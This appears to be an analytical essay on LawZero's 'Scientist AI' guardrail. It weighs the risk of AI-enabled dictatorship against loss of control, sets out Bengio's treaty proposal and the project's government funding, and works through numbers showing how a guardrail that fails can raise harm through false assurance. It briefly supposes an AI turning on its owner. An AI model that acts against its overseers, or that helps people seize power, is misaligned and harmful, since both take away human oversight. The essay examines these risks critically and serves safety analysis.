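A system without goals of its own can still serve the goals of whoever uses it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no goals. People chose the target, studied the equipment and planned the attack. A powerful predictor could do much of that kind of studying and planning. It could identify which officials would probably resist a coup, or estimate which message would best turn voters against a rival.

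The guardrail offers limited protection against this. A government that wanted to crush its opponents could leave political repression off the list of harms or remove the guardrail. Even an honest operator might miss a plot that someone had divided into harmless-looking questions.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is now probably more likely than a loss of control over AI. His estimate changed partly because he has become more optimistic about preventing a loss of control. He fears that a small group could use AI to watch everyone, shape public opinion, find and kill opponents, and develop weapons that no other country could resist. Such a regime might be harder to overthrow than earlier dictatorships.

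If this objection holds, D, the amount by which success reduces the risk, is smaller. Suppose the 20 per cent default risk consists of 12 points from loss of control and 8 from people using AI to seize power. If success halves only the risk from loss of control, D falls from 10 points to 6, and the break-even chance of success rises from 3 to 5 per cent.

Success could even increase the second part. A would-be dictator today has to consider that a powerful AI might turn on its owner. If Scientist AI removed that worry, more people might try to seize power. If this added 2 points of risk, D would fall to 4 and the project would need a 7.5 per cent chance of success.

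Bengio's proposed answer is a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI only in safe ways, would not use it to dominate other countries, and would share the benefits. A coalition of perhaps ten governments would control the most powerful systems, so that no single leader could misuse them.

Wiblin pointed out that such a coalition could oppress everyone outside it, or one member could take it over. The member countries' leaders could also join forces against their own people, and unlike companies, they already have armies. Bengio would begin with democracies and a clear contract, then expand the group to the whole world, though he doesn't claim this is certain to work.

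LawZero faces a small version of the same problem. According to BetaKit, it chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure. If the full C$300 million arrives, two governments will have supplied about 86 per cent of the roughly US$250 million it is known to have raised. Nothing suggests they have tried to steer its research, and two democracies are probably better funders than one company. But they may expect some influence over who can use a system they paid for.

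### False assurance

A safety label can also do harm if people respond by dropping other precautions. Suppose human reviewers catch half of an agent's dangerous actions. If a company adds a guardrail that catches 60 per cent of them, and the two make independent mistakes, only 20 per cent get through. If the company then dismisses the reviewers to save money, 40 per cent get through, still fewer than the original 50. But if the guardrail really catches only 30 per cent, 70 per cent get through, more than before the company added it.

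Some public descriptions of Scientist AI already go beyond the evidence. In LawZero's announcement of the government funding, German digital minister Karsten Wildberger called the planned system "inherently safe" and said it works "purely on the basis of facts". But most of its data would be records of what people have said, and the argument for its safety depends on untested assumptions. According to Be Giant, LawZero's aim for 2027 is to show that "for the first time, AI can be put under human control".

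That argument probably won't apply to the products due in 2027, because early versions are unlikely to meet all its conditions. A customer who has read about the argument could easily assume it applies to them.

Even a guardrail that works as intended could increase the total harm. If it halves the harm each agent does, and the company responds by running three times as many agents, the total rises by half. This is a realistic concern because Bengio expects reliability to become a crucial selling point, and banks and armies that now hesitate to use agents might start using them.

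False assurance mainly reduces the value of partial success. In one of the earlier examples, an early guardrail provided two thirds of the benefit needed to justify the project. That benefit would disappear if companies were just as likely to adopt a guardrail that didn't work as one that did, and the bad one did as much harm as the good one prevented.

Unlike most of the other problems, this one is largely under LawZero's control. It could state which of the theory's conditions each product meets, and refuse to sell to companies that plan to remove their other checks. Companies could also count the dangerous actions that get through across all their agents, rather than per agent, before and after they install the guardrail.
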